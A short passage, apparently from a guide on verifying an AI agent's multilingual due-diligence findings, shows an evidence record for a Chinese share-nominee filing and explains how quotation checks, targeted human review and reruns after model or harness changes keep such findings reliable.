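| Names as written | 林美华; 阮文雄 |
| Original passage | 林美华所持股份系为阮文雄代持 |
| Translation | The shares held by Lin Meihua are held on behalf of 阮文雄 |
| Source | Filing by the Xiamen firm, with page and date |
| Still uncertain | Whether 阮文雄 is the Nguyễn Văn Hùng in the Vietnamese registry |
| Searches | Languages, sources and forms of each name tried |

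Ordinary code can confirm that the quoted passage appears in the filing, which catches invented quotations with almost no effort. A Chinese-speaking reviewer can then check one line and the text around it instead of reading forty pages. The translation leaves 阮文雄 in Chinese characters because writing "Nguyen Van Hung" would present an unproven match as a fact.

These records also reduce the work of later tests, because each finding that a reviewer has confirmed or corrected can become a new test item. The bank will need to rerun the test after each change of model, retriever, prompt or harness before it relies on the agent again, because any of these changes can alter the results in one language and not another.
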